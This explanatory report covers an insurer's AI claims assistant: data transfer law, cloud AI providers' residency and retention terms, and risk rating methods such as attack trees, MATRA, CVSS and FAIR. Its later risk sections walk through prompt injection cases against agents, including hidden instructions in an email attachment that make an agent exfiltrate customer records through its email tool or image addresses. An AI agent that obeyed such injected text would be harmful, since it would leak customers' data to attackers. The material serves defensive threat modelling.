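The insurer can reasonably rely on the framework today. It should still sign the standard clauses with the provider now, to take effect if the framework is annulled. It should also list an annulment in its threat model beside the withdrawal of the model (T9). Either could stop the assistant without an attack, and a court may give less notice than a provider, as in 2020, when the Court of Justice allowed no grace period.

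### The CLOUD Act

The US CLOUD Act of 2018 grew out of a dispute over a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. It requires communications and cloud providers under US jurisdiction to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it. The Act very likely covers a US company that hosts a language model. Moving the model to Frankfurt doesn't put the data beyond the Act's reach if the US company can still access it. Choosing a European supplier may not do so either, since a foreign company that does business in the US can also come under US jurisdiction.

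Under the Act, US authorities need a warrant, subpoena or court order to obtain data from foreign servers, usually in a criminal investigation. The surveillance at issue in the Schrems and Latombe cases is authorised by other laws, so a security team should assess the two kinds of access separately.

A provider can ask a US court to cancel or narrow an order. The CLOUD Act has a special procedure for orders that conflict with foreign law, but only where the foreign government has an agreement with the US under the Act, as the UK and Australia do. Where there is no agreement, the provider must rely on a vaguer doctrine of respect for foreign law.

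Under Article 48 of the GDPR, the EU recognises a foreign court's order to disclose data only if the order rests on an international agreement, although the transfer may be lawful on another ground. A provider could therefore be legally required in one country to disclose data that the GDPR forbids it to hand over.

Large US providers say they examine each request, try to redirect the authorities to the customer, and challenge orders they consider excessive. Amazon Web Services said in 2025 that it had not given the US government any business or government customer's content stored outside the US since it began reporting the figure in 2020. This is useful evidence that such disclosures are rare, although it comes from an interested party and covers only one provider.

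Even if it rarely happens, a provider may still have to give customer data to a foreign government. In June 2025, a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, to guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without France's agreement. Carniaux replied that he could not guarantee this, but that no such transfer had ever happened. A threat model could therefore rate the risk as low likelihood and, for medical reports, high impact. How long the provider keeps each request to the AI system matters as much as where it keeps it, because the provider can't hand over data it no longer has.

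### Stricter and looser rules

Some health and finance rules go beyond the GDPR. Under section 393 of book five of Germany's Social Code, hospitals, doctors and statutory health insurers may process health data in the cloud only in the EEA, Switzerland or a country with an adequacy decision, and only with a processor that has an establishment in Germany. Standard contractual clauses aren't enough, so if the Data Privacy Framework became invalid, a hospital would have to stop sending patient data to a cloud service in the US. The rule doesn't apply to the claims insurer because it isn't a statutory health insurer.

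Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required insurers' technology contracts to state the countries or regions where the provider will store and process data, and to oblige the provider to give advance notice of any change. A contract that promises only "global infrastructure" would not comply. The Act doesn't require the places to be in the EU, so a contract that names Virginia could comply.

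China's conditions for exporting personal data depend on how many people the data covers and how sensitive it is. Under rules from March 2024, a company generally needs no special procedure to export ordinary personal data on fewer than 100,000 people in a calendar year. Between 100,000 and a million, it needs a filed standard contract or a certification, and above a million it must pass a government security assessment. For sensitive data, such as medical records, it needs the contract or certification even for one person, and must pass the assessment from 10,000 people. Some transfers are exempt, including some involving contracts and staff records.

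Operators of critical infrastructure in China must also store personal data there. Companies need official approval before giving personal data stored in China to a foreign court or police force. This rule counters the CLOUD Act more directly than anything in the GDPR. An insurance group that wanted to use the same assistant in Shanghai would probably need a separate model there.

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 allows transfers to any country unless the government restricts them, which is the reverse of the GDPR's default. Rules from November 2025 let the government name categories of data that especially large or risky data handlers must keep in India. Most duties under the Act were to start 18 months after those rules, so a company planning for 2027 can't assume that transfers will remain as unrestricted as they are now.

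India already has a stricter rule for payments. Since 2018, the Reserve Bank of India has required payment companies to store their full transaction data only in India, with an exception for the foreign part of international payments. They may process a domestic payment abroad, but must bring the data back to India and delete it abroad within one business day or 24 hours, whichever is sooner. An AI provider abroad that kept requests containing this data for 30 days to check for abuse would break the rule.

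### Can weights and vectors be personal data?

All these rules apply to personal data, which includes a customer's email. It is less clear whether a trained model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, contain personal data. If they do, copying the model to another country can be a transfer too.

German regulators have disagreed about whether a language model stores personal data. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that it doesn't, so merely holding a model isn't processing. Baden-Württemberg's authority was more cautious that October. According to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*, it noted that numbers which encode data may identify a person, and that providers must check whether outsiders could extract personal data from the model.

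The EDPB (2024) came down closer to the second view in an opinion that December. It found that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and that regulators can't treat every model trained on personal data as anonymous. They have to decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant for every person in the training data, taking into account all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use:

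- the likelihood of extracting that person's data directly from the model
- the likelihood of getting it, on purpose or by accident, through queries

A model built to reproduce someone's data, such as one tuned on recordings to imitate a person's voice, can never count as anonymous. For other models, the EDPB expects a thorough evaluation by default, and notes that resisting known attacks is evidence only about those attacks. Adaptive attackers exposed the same weakness in the defences against prompt injection.

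The insurer doesn't train the model it rents, so the opinion matters less to it than to the provider. Downloading a published model to Germany wouldn't be an export of data from the EU. But if the insurer trained a model on old claims letters, it should assume that the weights contain personal data until tests give good reason to think otherwise. Sending the weights to a US company would then need the same legal tool as sending the letters.

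Search indexes are usually an easier case. *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025), guidance from the conference of Germany's data protection authorities (DSK), describes a typical system that stores each passage of a document together with its vector (embedding). Moving that database abroad therefore moves the text too. DSK also points out that a company can easily correct or delete what is in the index, which is an advantage over training.

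Vectors without the text are harder to classify. The EDPB's opinion is about models, but its reasoning that information can relate to a person even when encoded seems to cover a vector filed under a claim number. Text can also be recovered from vectors. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues recovered 92% of short 32-token passages exactly.

However, the Court of Justice held in September 2025, in a case between the EU's data protection supervisor and its bank resolution authority, that pseudonymised data isn't necessarily personal for a recipient who can't reasonably identify anyone. A storage company that held only unlabelled vectors, and had no access to the model that made them, might be such a recipient. The provider that runs the embedding model is much less likely to qualify.

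The insurer should also check how it creates the vectors. If it uses the US provider's embedding service, it has to send the provider the text of every claims file it wants to search, including medical reports from claims that no handler will reopen. This would transfer far more data than the assistant's daily traffic, and would remove much of the protection gained by limiting each request to one claim. The insurer could avoid this by running an embedding model in its own data centre, or by having the assistant look up claims by number without a vector index.

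## How can data be kept in a region, and what do provider commitments leave open?

The insurer could keep its search index in Germany by running its own embedding model, but the index is only one of many copies of its data that an AI system makes. The insurer can't rely much on a provider's promise to keep data in Frankfurt until it knows which copies the promise covers.

### Where a request leaves data

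The prompt and the output pass through the memory of the provider's machines while the model runs. The provider may also cache some intermediate calculations so the next request with the same opening runs faster. Some interfaces save the whole conversation so a developer can continue it later. Providers also keep logs to detect abuse, and their staff may read parts of them. Any memory kept between sessions would be another copy of the data, as would the weights of a model trained on old claims letters.

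People make copies too. A developer reporting a fault may paste the failing request, including the medical report it contains, into a support ticket. Each outside tool an agent calls also receives data and keeps it under its own terms.

Suppose the insurer rents its model from OpenAI, whose documentation covers most of these copies. The table compares the default settings with a setup that uses the European endpoint (web address) and zero data retention, under which OpenAI normally stores no prompts or outputs after answering. The insurer itself chose to keep the assistant's own logs for 90 days.

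| Copy | Default settings | European endpoint, zero retention |
|---|---|---|
| Emails, claims files, drafts, backups | Germany, as long as the insurer keeps the claim | Same |
| Search index | Germany, until the insurer deletes the passage | Same |
| Assistant's own logs | Germany, 90 days | Same |
| Prompt and output while the model runs | Any country OpenAI uses, seconds | EEA or Switzerland, seconds |
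| Prompt cache | Where the model ran, up to 24 hours | EEA or Switzerland, up to 24 hours |
| Saved responses | OpenAI, 30 days or more on some endpoints | None |
| Abuse log and any human review of it | OpenAI, up to 30 days | None, with exceptions |
| Support requests and usage data | Any country, no stated limit | Same |
| Memory and fine-tuned weights | None, because the assistant uses neither | Same |
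| Outside tools | None, because all four tools run in Germany | Same |

Even under zero retention, OpenAI scans uploaded images for child sexual abuse material and keeps suspected images for manual review. The scan could wrongly flag a photograph of an injury. OpenAI can also withdraw a customer's zero retention for a particular model by giving written notice.

Developers can accidentally undo retention and residency protections. OpenAI's hosted search index keeps documents until the customer deletes them, even in an account with zero retention. Its data residency commitment also excludes "system data", which includes the schema defining the fields the model fills in, so developers should keep customer names out of field labels.

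The insurer needs OpenAI's approval for stricter retention controls before it can use the European region, for which OpenAI charges 10% extra on eligible models released since 5 March 2026.

### What the five providers promise

Providers make separate commitments about where they store data on disk (storage at rest) and where they run the model on it (inference). OpenAI lets developers store data in Australia, Canada, India or Japan, but doesn't promise to run the model there. Its business customers got European storage for ChatGPT in February 2025 but European inference only in January 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing data residency in Europe* (2025).

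Anthropic's *Data residency* lists only two inference settings for its own developer service, "us" and "global", and only US storage. A customer who wants Claude to run in Europe therefore has to use it through a cloud company. InfoQ (2026) reported that Microsoft's cloud had no European zone for Claude in July. The article quotes a Reddit user who says a client, a large Dutch bank, refuses to use Claude on Microsoft's cloud for that reason.

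For models it sells directly, including OpenAI's, Microsoft offers processing within one geography or anywhere in an EU-wide zone. Google Cloud has European endpoints for listed models, and AWS's *Geographic cross-Region inference* describes a similar option for Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models.

Retention depends on the model as well as the company. Anthropic's *Covered Models* names the powerful models whose prompts and outputs Anthropic requires every platform to keep for at least 30 days by default. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* and Google Cloud's abuse-monitoring terms also set different rules for different models. In late 2026, the main terms compare as follows:

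| | Inference in the EU | Storage in the EU | Content kept to detect abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, for supported models | Yes | Up to 30 days, or none with approval |
| Anthropic's own service | No | No | At least 30 days for covered models |
| Microsoft, models it sells directly | Yes | Yes | Samples of flagged content, or none with approval |
| Google Cloud | Yes, for listed models | Yes | Suspicious prompts to most Google models, up to 90 days; everything sent to Claude Fable or OpenAI's GPT Sol, up to 30 days |
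| Amazon Bedrock | Yes, with EU routing | Yes | Flagged traffic to most OpenAI models and all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, up to 30 days |

These periods can depend on the type of contract. Google exempts customers who have negotiated a master agreement from the 90-day logging, so customers who accepted the online terms get less privacy when using the same model.

Microsoft says that its employees in the EEA review flagged content from deployments there. This commitment is useful because access from outside the EEA can count as a data transfer.

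Google Cloud's residency commitment excludes its ready-made retrieval engine, its memory service and answers based on Google Search. The search feature also stores queries for up to three days, and Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* describes no way to turn this off. If the insurer let the assistant look up repair firms on the web, claim details could end up in the stored queries.

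### When requests move between regions

Under Amazon's EU option, a request made in Frankfurt can run in another EU region. Amazon normally stores data only where the request started, but it keeps any abuse-detection copy where the model ran. This routing would meet a commitment to keep data in the EU, but not one to keep it in Germany. In May, Amazon began routing requests this way automatically for one of its retrieval services, according to AWS's *Cross-region inference for knowledge bases with structured data store*.

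Routing can also take data out of the EU. When demand is high, Microsoft can process European customers' Copilot requests in the US, Canada or Australia. Administrators can switch off this "flex routing", but it is on by default for eligible customers who joined after 25 March 2026. itelio's *Enabling Flex Routing in the EU and EFTA*, a copy of Microsoft's notice, says Microsoft would switch it on for European customers more generally on 17 April. Microsoft tells older customers to check their setting, which is useful for any organisation whose threat model still assumes that data stays in the EU.

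Turning on a new model can have the same effect. In Google's Gemini Enterprise app, an administrator in the EU who turns on Gemini 3.6 Flash accepts a warning that traffic will go to the global region, according to Google Cloud's *Data residency for Gemini Enterprise Standard and Plus Editions*. An administrator who only wants a better model may accept the warning without paying attention to it.

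### How one new model changed the retention terms

Before June 2026, companies could use Claude on Bedrock without their prompts leaving Amazon's systems. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that to use Fable 5, customers then had to let Anthropic keep prompts and outputs for 30 days, with human review.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives a reasonable security argument for keeping data. Some attacks become visible only across many requests, as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt until one works. But the same log also holds sensitive data from legitimate customers, such as an insurer's medical reports.

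Anthropic partly relaxed its data retention requirement after business customers complained. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* describes a new system that would store monitoring data in cloud infrastructure controlled by the customer. The headline overstates the change, because 30-day retention is still the default. Eligible customers can have zero retention while Anthropic introduces the new system, but on Bedrock that option ends on 31 December 2026.

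The companies' documents also conflict on who holds the data. AWS's *Data retention*, apparently an older page, says that Amazon shares Fable 5 prompts with Anthropic, while its abuse-detection page says that Amazon keeps them and shares nothing. Google says customers must agree to share Fable 5 data with Anthropic, while Anthropic says the retained data stays in Google's cloud. The insurer would need a written answer from both companies.

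A retention promise tied to one model can last only until that model retires. Anthropic didn't change the terms for older models, so a customer could refuse Fable 5 and carry on as before, but perhaps only for another year or so.

### The preservation order against OpenAI

A court can also override a provider's promise to delete data. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang in New York ordered OpenAI to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other news organisations were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted the logs as evidence.

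The order covered ordinary ChatGPT users and API customers without a zero retention agreement, according to the OpenAI notice that Willison quotes. It didn't affect ChatGPT Enterprise. OpenAI asked the court to reconsider, but Wang refused. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that District Judge Sidney Stein refused too, on 26 June. Stein called it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they were infringing copyright.

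OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September, under an agreement the court approved in October. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* explains that OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except logs of requests from the EEA, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep preserving data from certain accounts.

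If the insurer had used OpenAI's default 30-day retention at the time, a request from late May would have been due for deletion by late June, but OpenAI would probably have had to keep it for another three months. This wouldn't have broken OpenAI's contract, because the 30-day promise had always allowed longer retention where the law required it. The European exception helped only at the end. Zero retention would have protected the insurer from the start, because the order applied only to logs that existed.

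A provider may also have to hand preserved conversations to the other side in a lawsuit. In December 2025, Magistrate Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to give the news organisations 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations, even though OpenAI was appealing, according to MLex's *OpenAI must turn over 20m ChatGPT conversations, US magistrate judge reiterates* (2025). Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that the news organisations later asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of deleting chat logs. Such accusations, whether or not they are true, give providers a reason to keep more data.

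### Giving the provider less to read

The insurer can remove identifying details before a request leaves Germany. Its software replaces a customer's name with PERSON_1 and the policy number with POLICY_1, and keeps the list of replacements in its own data centre. The model drafts a letter to PERSON_1, and the software then puts the real name back.

Such software misses some identifying details. Suppose it catches 99% of them and a typical email contains 20. If the misses are independent, it catches all 20 in 0.99²⁰ ≈ 82% of emails, so nearly one email in five still identifies someone. The medical facts often have to stay too, because the model needs them to summarise the injury. In a small town, "the church organist who fell from the loft" identifies someone even without a name. Redaction is inexpensive and reduces the harm from every later copy, but the insurer should still treat what it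 sends as personal data.

Customer-held keys protect stored copies. The provider encrypts each record with a data key, then encrypts that key with a master key held in the customer's key system. To read the record, the provider needs the customer's system to unlock the data key. If the customer withdraws permission, the provider can no longer read the stored records.

The model still needs readable text, so these keys don't protect a request during inference. They also don't cover every stored copy. OpenAI's version protects data that its features save for the customer, but zero retention eliminates most of that data anyway. Google doesn't use customers' keys to encrypt its abuse logs or disk caches.

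Confidential computing is meant to protect data while the model runs. The processor encrypts the program's memory so that the cloud company's staff and operating system can't read it. Before sending anything, the insurer's software checks what it is talking to:

1. The hardware computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the software it has loaded, and signs it with a key built into the chip.
2. The insurer's software checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the version it expects.
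3. If both are right, it encrypts the request so that only that protected program can read it.

The hash identifies the software but doesn't show that the software is harmless. Encrypted memory won't stop an approved program from writing prompts to an abuse log, so the insurer or an auditor has to inspect the code. The insurer also has to trust the chip's maker, and researchers with physical access to such machines have extracted secrets from them. Confidential computing is most useful against a rogue employee at the provider (T8), provided it covers every machine that handles readable text, including the filters.

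### Sovereign clouds and the insurer's own hardware

A sovereign cloud is a separate set of data centres with local staff and control. Amazon runs one for Europe and warns in its documentation that services there may differ from those in other regions. This separation makes access from the US harder, but a US-owned cloud may still be subject to the CLOUD Act. A European-owned operator is less exposed, but may not have the right to run the leading closed models.

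The insurer could also download an open-weight model, whose trained weights are public, and run it in its own data centre. This would remove the provider from the data flow diagram, and nobody outside the insurer could change or retire the model (T9). To read the requests, an intruder would have to break into the insurer instead of the provider (T8), which is an improvement only if the insurer protects its servers at least as well as the provider does.

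The hardware is expensive. The weights alone need this much memory:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

The Next Web reports that the French company Mistral released the weights of Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters, in October 2026. At 8 bits per parameter, the weights take up 1,000 GB. The insurer would need at least eight chips with 141 GB of memory each, which would leave little room for claims text. A smaller model needs much less memory and may be good enough for routine letters.

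The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. On Amazon's own coding test, its open-weight Ergo passed 65% of tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85%, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). Coding scores are weak evidence of how well a model handles German claims letters, so the insurer should compare the models on its own old cases. Security may be a bigger problem, because the open-weight models in Kurakin and colleagues' tests almost never withstood prompt injection. Using one to keep data in the region could therefore make the assistant easier to hijack.

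The strongest open-weight models are Chinese. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' growing use of these models, citing Airbnb and DoorDash as examples. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) reports that the chairs call the trend a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. The chairs want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

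The recommendations don't bind a German insurer, though they could matter to one with a US parent. A downloaded model can't send claims data to China from a server with no outside connection, and a model from any country could contain a backdoor. The chairs' warning about removal is worth taking seriously in either case, so the insurer should design the assistant so that changing models doesn't require rewriting the tools.

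### Contract terms and tests

If the insurer stays with a hosted model, the contract should name the exact service, model and deployment type, because one company can offer very different terms for each. It should state the countries for storage and inference separately, and a retention period for every copy in the first table. Several other terms are worth negotiating:

- a list of subprocessors (the provider's own subcontractors), with notice of changes and a right to leave
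- notice of any change to retention or routing, long enough for the insurer to switch models
- notice of any court order covering the insurer's data, unless the law forbids it
- limits on where support staff work and what they can see
- a deadline for deleting logs, caches and backups when the contract ends

A subprocessor may handle requests even when they are sent to a European endpoint. OpenAI uses the network company Cloudflare to receive requests, and has set up the service to decrypt them within the chosen region. Support data may also need separate attention. Microsoft (2025) stores it in Europe for its main business services, but customers of some Azure services must take an extra step to get the same commitment.

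The insurer can check many settings itself. Microsoft's service shows the property "ContentLogging" as "false" once storage for abuse monitoring is off. Google has a command that shows whether caching is on, and Anthropic's own service includes in each response the location where inference ran.

Trying to violate a setting gives better evidence that it works than reading it does. On Bedrock, the insurer can set retention to "none" and call a model that requires retention. Amazon should refuse the call. With OpenAI, the insurer can ask the service to save a made-up claim despite zero retention, then try to retrieve it. It should also set its own firewall to block every OpenAI address except the European one, and confirm that a request to the global address fails.

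These tests can't prove that no other copy exists, because they show only what the provider's software reports or how it responds. The insurer depends on independent audits for what the tests can't show, and should check that those audits cover the AI service and its abuse logs as well as the data centres.

Somebody at the insurer also has to read the provider's change notices. Microsoft's published log of changes to its EU Data Boundary, for example, includes a new "global" deployment type that may process customer data outside the boundary. The insurer could run the technical checks automatically every night and have the assistant stop sending claims data if any check fails.

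## How are threats turned into a rating of the remaining risk?

The insurer has nine threats and more possible controls than it can pay for at once. A risk rating puts the threats in order and shows how much each control would help. Most methods combine likelihood (how probable the harm is over some period) with impact (how much damage it would do). The team rates each threat's inherent risk (without the controls) and its residual risk (with them).

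Likelihood is usually harder to judge, especially when an attack takes several steps and the attacker has several ways to carry out each one.

### Attack trees

An attack tree starts with the attacker's goal and branches into the ways of reaching it. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) uses the example of a safe. A thief can pick the lock, cut the safe open or learn the combination. Any one of these is enough, so they form an OR node. To learn the combination by eavesdropping, the thief has to listen in and also get the owner to say it aloud, so these two steps form an AND node.

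The analyst gives each of the lowest steps a value and works upwards. If the values are costs, an OR node takes the cost of its cheapest branch, and an AND node takes the sum of its branches. In Schneier's example, the cheapest attack without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe. Paying the employee better might raise the bribe to $80,000, but the thief would then switch to a $60,000 attack, presumably hiring thugs. The pay rise would therefore add only $40,000 to the cost of the cheapest attack, although it adds $60,000 to the bribe.

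The values in an attack tree depend on who is attacking, since a fraudster and a bored student will accept different costs and risks. A tree may also be missing branches, so Schneier suggests having someone else add to it.

### MATRA and the booking platform

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) turns attack trees into a rating method for AI agents. Its case study is a developer who runs an online booking platform alone and uses OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to answer customer email, run commands and query the live database. The developer gives the agent instructions through the messaging app Telegram. OpenClaw resembles the claims assistant but has far more power.

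The analyst first draws a data flow diagram and lists the assets. The owner then rates how bad it would be to lose the confidentiality, integrity or availability of each one:

- low: limited damage and a quick recovery
- moderate: noticeable damage, and recovery takes effort and extra resources
- high: major disruption or heavy losses, and recovery is slow or impossible

For each serious harm, the analyst builds an attack tree and rates every route in it twice. Capability fit compares the attacker's skill with the skill the route needs. An unskilled attacker is a high fit for an easy route and a low fit for a hard one. Residual success is the chance that the route works despite the existing controls. A table combines the two into a likelihood:

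| Capability fit | Low residual success | Moderate residual success | High residual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | low | low | moderate |
| Moderate | low | moderate | high |
| High | moderate | high | high |

An attack usually has several objectives, and the attacker needs all of them. MATRA takes the easiest route to each objective, because the attacker will choose it, and then the hardest objective, because that is where the attack is most likely to fail:

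likelihood of the harm = minimum over objectives of (maximum over routes)

The final score matches the product of likelihood and impact, with low, moderate and high counting as 1, 2 and 3. It runs from 1 (very low) to 9 (very high).

In the main example, a malicious customer with little technical skill sends a support email with instructions hidden in an attachment. The customer has to steer the model and extract other customers' records. Both steps are highly likely to succeed in the default set-up, and the impact is high, so the score is 9.

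Running the agent's commands in a sandbox with no network connection stops it from uploading the records with a command. But the score stays at 9 because the agent can still email the records with its messaging tool, which runs outside the sandbox, or put them in the address of a picture, which Telegram loads automatically. Van hamme and colleagues lower the score to 3 with a list of permitted email recipients and a filter that removes suspicious web addresses from the agent's replies, though these controls don't make the injection itself less likely.

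In another example, which involves no attacker, the developer asks the agent to cancel unpaid bookings older than 90 days, and the agent writes a database command that leaves out "unpaid". The command cancels every old booking, customers get false notices, and the payment system tries to issue refunds. This threat scores 6, or 3 if the agent has a read-only database role, but with that role the agent couldn't cancel the unpaid bookings either. Van hamme and colleagues also suggest having a person confirm each change before the database saves it, so the agent could still cancel bookings.

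### Do the scores follow from the tables?

The drop in the data theft score from 9 to 3 is doubtful. If one way of stealing the records takes little skill (high capability fit) and the new controls make it unlikely to work (low residual success), the table gives a moderate likelihood, which combines with high impact to score 6. The published 3 is right only if every way of stealing the records takes at least moderate skill, but Van hamme and colleagues describe an attack that takes no technical sophistication beyond writing a convincing message.

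A third example has a similar problem. A competitor with moderate skill tricks the agent into overloading the database, and limits on queries lower the score from 9 to 3. On the paper's scale, such an attacker is a high fit for any route that doesn't need high skill. One of the routes is a single query that joins the bookings table to itself, which hardly seems to need high skill. If it doesn't, this score should also be 6.

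Van hamme and colleagues treat the accident differently. They rate a model error as moderately likely, with no control to stop it. Their table would combine moderate and high into a high likelihood, for a starting score of 9, but they cap the likelihood at moderate. The cap is sensible because a missing control doesn't make the model err more often, but it isn't part of the method they define. With the cap, the starting score is 6, and the fall to 3 is correct.

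Accidental damage to the database is also rated moderate in the impact assessment, but its score uses high because the method takes the worst impact rating across all threat sources. An honest mistake therefore gets the same impact rating as an attack. With a moderate rating, the score would fall from 4 to 2.

The advice still holds despite these problems, because a read-only role does stop the agent from changing bookings. The numbers are less safe to use, because if a company approves systems that score 4 or less, the agent would go live with a score of 3 but not with a 6.

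### The claims assistant on the same scale

The insurer's team might rate five of its threats like this, with likelihood first and impact second:

| Threat | Original design | Main new controls | With controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1: unjustified refund | high × low = 3 | Handler approves; account on file | low × low = 1 |
| T3: another customer's medical report in a reply | moderate × high = 6 | Software compares claim numbers | low × high = 3 |
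| T4: doctored repair invoice | moderate × moderate = 4 | None that stops it | 4 |
| T5: wrong statement about cover | high × moderate = 6 | None beyond the handler's check | 6 |
| T8: intruder reads requests at the provider | low × high = 3 | Less data sent; zero retention | low × high = 3 |

In these invented ratings, the most serious remaining risk is a confidently stated mistake about insurance cover, which no injection filter will catch.

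### Attack-defence trees with CVSS

Security teams already use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to score software flaws from 0 to 10. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break* applies it to a healthcare assistant by way of attack-defence trees, which also show where each control acts. Each step in an attack gets an exploitability score:

E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

The factors cover how close the attacker has to be (AV), how complex the attack is (AC), what privileges it requires (PR) and whether another user has to do something (UI). The analysts take the ratings from published software flaws that resemble each step. As in MATRA, they use the easiest step's rating when the steps are alternatives and the hardest step's rating when all the steps are necessary. They add impact only at the attacker's goal, to avoid counting the same harm at every step.

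In one attack, someone gains control of the model's input and then injects a prompt to alter medical advice. The easiest version has a CVSS exploitability score of 3.89. Adding the impact score of 3.60 gives 7.49, which CVSS rounds up to 7.5.

| Controls | Exploitability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 7.5 |
| Protect the easiest way to reach the model | 2.84 | 6.5 |
| Protect every way to reach the model | 1.62 | 5.3 |
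| Add guardrails against injected prompts only | 2.22 | 5.9 |
| Protect every way in and require human approval | 1.62 | 5.3 |

Human approval doesn't lower the score further in the last row, because reaching the model is already just as hard. The paper presents this as a way to avoid paying twice for the same reduction. The insurer's result would differ, because anyone can reach its model by email. Protecting logins wouldn't lower its score, but guardrails would bring it to 5.9, and adding human approval would bring it to 5.3.

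Even 5.9 is generous. The guardrails include marks that separate instructions from data, which adaptive attackers usually beat.

Another flaw is that the method rates the injection's complexity by a majority vote among the routes to the model and counts a tie as high complexity. The paper calls this conservative, but high complexity lowers the score. Adding three difficult routes to the published tree would therefore cut the score from 7.5 to 5.9, even though the attacker could still use all the easy ones.

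Logs and alerts also leave the score unchanged, because they don't make an individual attack harder. But they can greatly reduce the insurer's losses if they help it notice the first bad refund quickly.

### Putting a price on the risk

FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk) measures risk in money. The Open Group's *Standard for Risk Taxonomy (O-RT), Version 3.0.1* defines risk as "the probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss". An analyst can estimate the frequency directly from past losses, or multiply the number of attempts or errors a year by the chance that each one causes a loss.

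The size of a loss has two parts. Primary loss, such as staff time and replacement costs, comes directly from the event. Secondary loss comes from the reactions of customers, regulators or the press, and includes fines, lawsuits and lost business.

For the wrong customer's medical report (T3), a calculation with invented figures might look like this:

| | Original design | With claim-number check |
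|---|---|---|
| Drafts a year with another customer's details | 40 | 4 |
| Chance that a handler sends the draft | 5% | 5% |
| Loss events a year | 2 | 0.2 |
| Primary loss per event | €3,000 | €3,000 |
| Chance of a secondary loss | 10% | 10% |
| Secondary loss when it happens | €50,000 | €50,000 |
| Average loss per event | €8,000 | €8,000 |
| **Average loss a year** | **€16,000** | **€1,600** |

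The check saves €14,400 a year, so it is worth buying at €5,000 a year. A fall from 6 to 3 on MATRA's scale doesn't show whether the check is worth its price.

A single figure makes a risk estimate look more certain than it is. The Open Group's *Standard for Risk Analysis (O-RA), Version 2.0.1* calls for ranges that the analyst expects to contain the true value 90% of the time. To test a range, the analyst imagines choosing between two bets that could each win $1,000. One pays if the true value falls inside the range, and the other pays if the spin of a wheel with a 90% chance of success wins. An analyst who prefers the wheel is less than 90% confident in the range, which means it is too narrow.

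A Monte Carlo simulation then draws values from all the ranges thousands of times. The results can form a loss exceedance curve, which shows the chance of losing more than any given amount in a year. Yearly losses vary widely even with the single figures above. If events happen at random, about 82% of years in the original design have no secondary loss and cost €5,400 on average, while the other 18% cost at least €53,000.

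### Where the ratings can mislead

**People have to estimate the likelihoods.** Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that MATRA relies on expert judgement, but argue that coarse scales limit false precision and that reviewers can challenge each recorded rating. FAIR involves training the estimators and using data where possible. The insurer could replace its guess of 5% with a measured rate by planting faulty drafts during the pilot, just as it can with refund requests.

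Public incident data can help in choosing routes. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, reports that MITRE analysed real OpenClaw incidents and identified techniques that attackers depend on. These findings are useful evidence about the agent in MATRA's case study, but incident data doesn't show how many attacks failed or how many users were never attacked.

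*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) explores a cheaper way to get estimates, in which a language model simulates cybersecurity experts with different profiles and the researchers average its answers. This is fast and repeatable, but the simulated experts share one model's blind spots, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among separate people.

Bad estimates would matter more if software acted on them. *RATION* (2026) proposes using quantified risk to control what AI agents may access. In such a system, a wrong estimate could allow a harmful action before anyone reviewed it.

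The insurer should rate the period after a fraudster's first success as a separate scenario. In FAIR, an attacker's decision to act depends on the expected gain, the effort and the risk of getting caught, and all three can change once the fraudster has an email that works. Under the original design's limit of 50 refunds a day, the insurer would lose at most €15,000 if it took three days to notice.

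MATRA partly accounts for clever attackers by assuming that they find the easiest route, but it can't account for a route that is missing from the tree.

If an attacker has ten independent routes that each work 10% of the time, there is a 65% chance that at least one works, but MATRA's rule counts only the route most likely to work. Van hamme and colleagues concede that the rule may underestimate risk when several moderate routes interact, and advise looking at all the open routes as well as the score. When an attack needs several steps to succeed, taking the lowest likelihood among them is cautious, because the chance that they all succeed can't be higher than that.

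One failure can also undo several controls. Another harm in the case study is that someone weakens the agent's security settings. An attacker who did this before attempting theft might switch off the list of permitted recipients, which would raise the theft score again.

FAIR treats the different forms of loss as independent, which makes expensive combinations look too rare. Suppose 10% of leaks lead to a lawsuit and 10% lead to a fine. If the two are independent, 1% of leaks lead to both, but if they always occur together, 10% do. The average loss is the same in either case, but the insurer pays for both ten times as often in the second. An analyst can build such links into a simulation, though the insurer will have little data on how strong they are.

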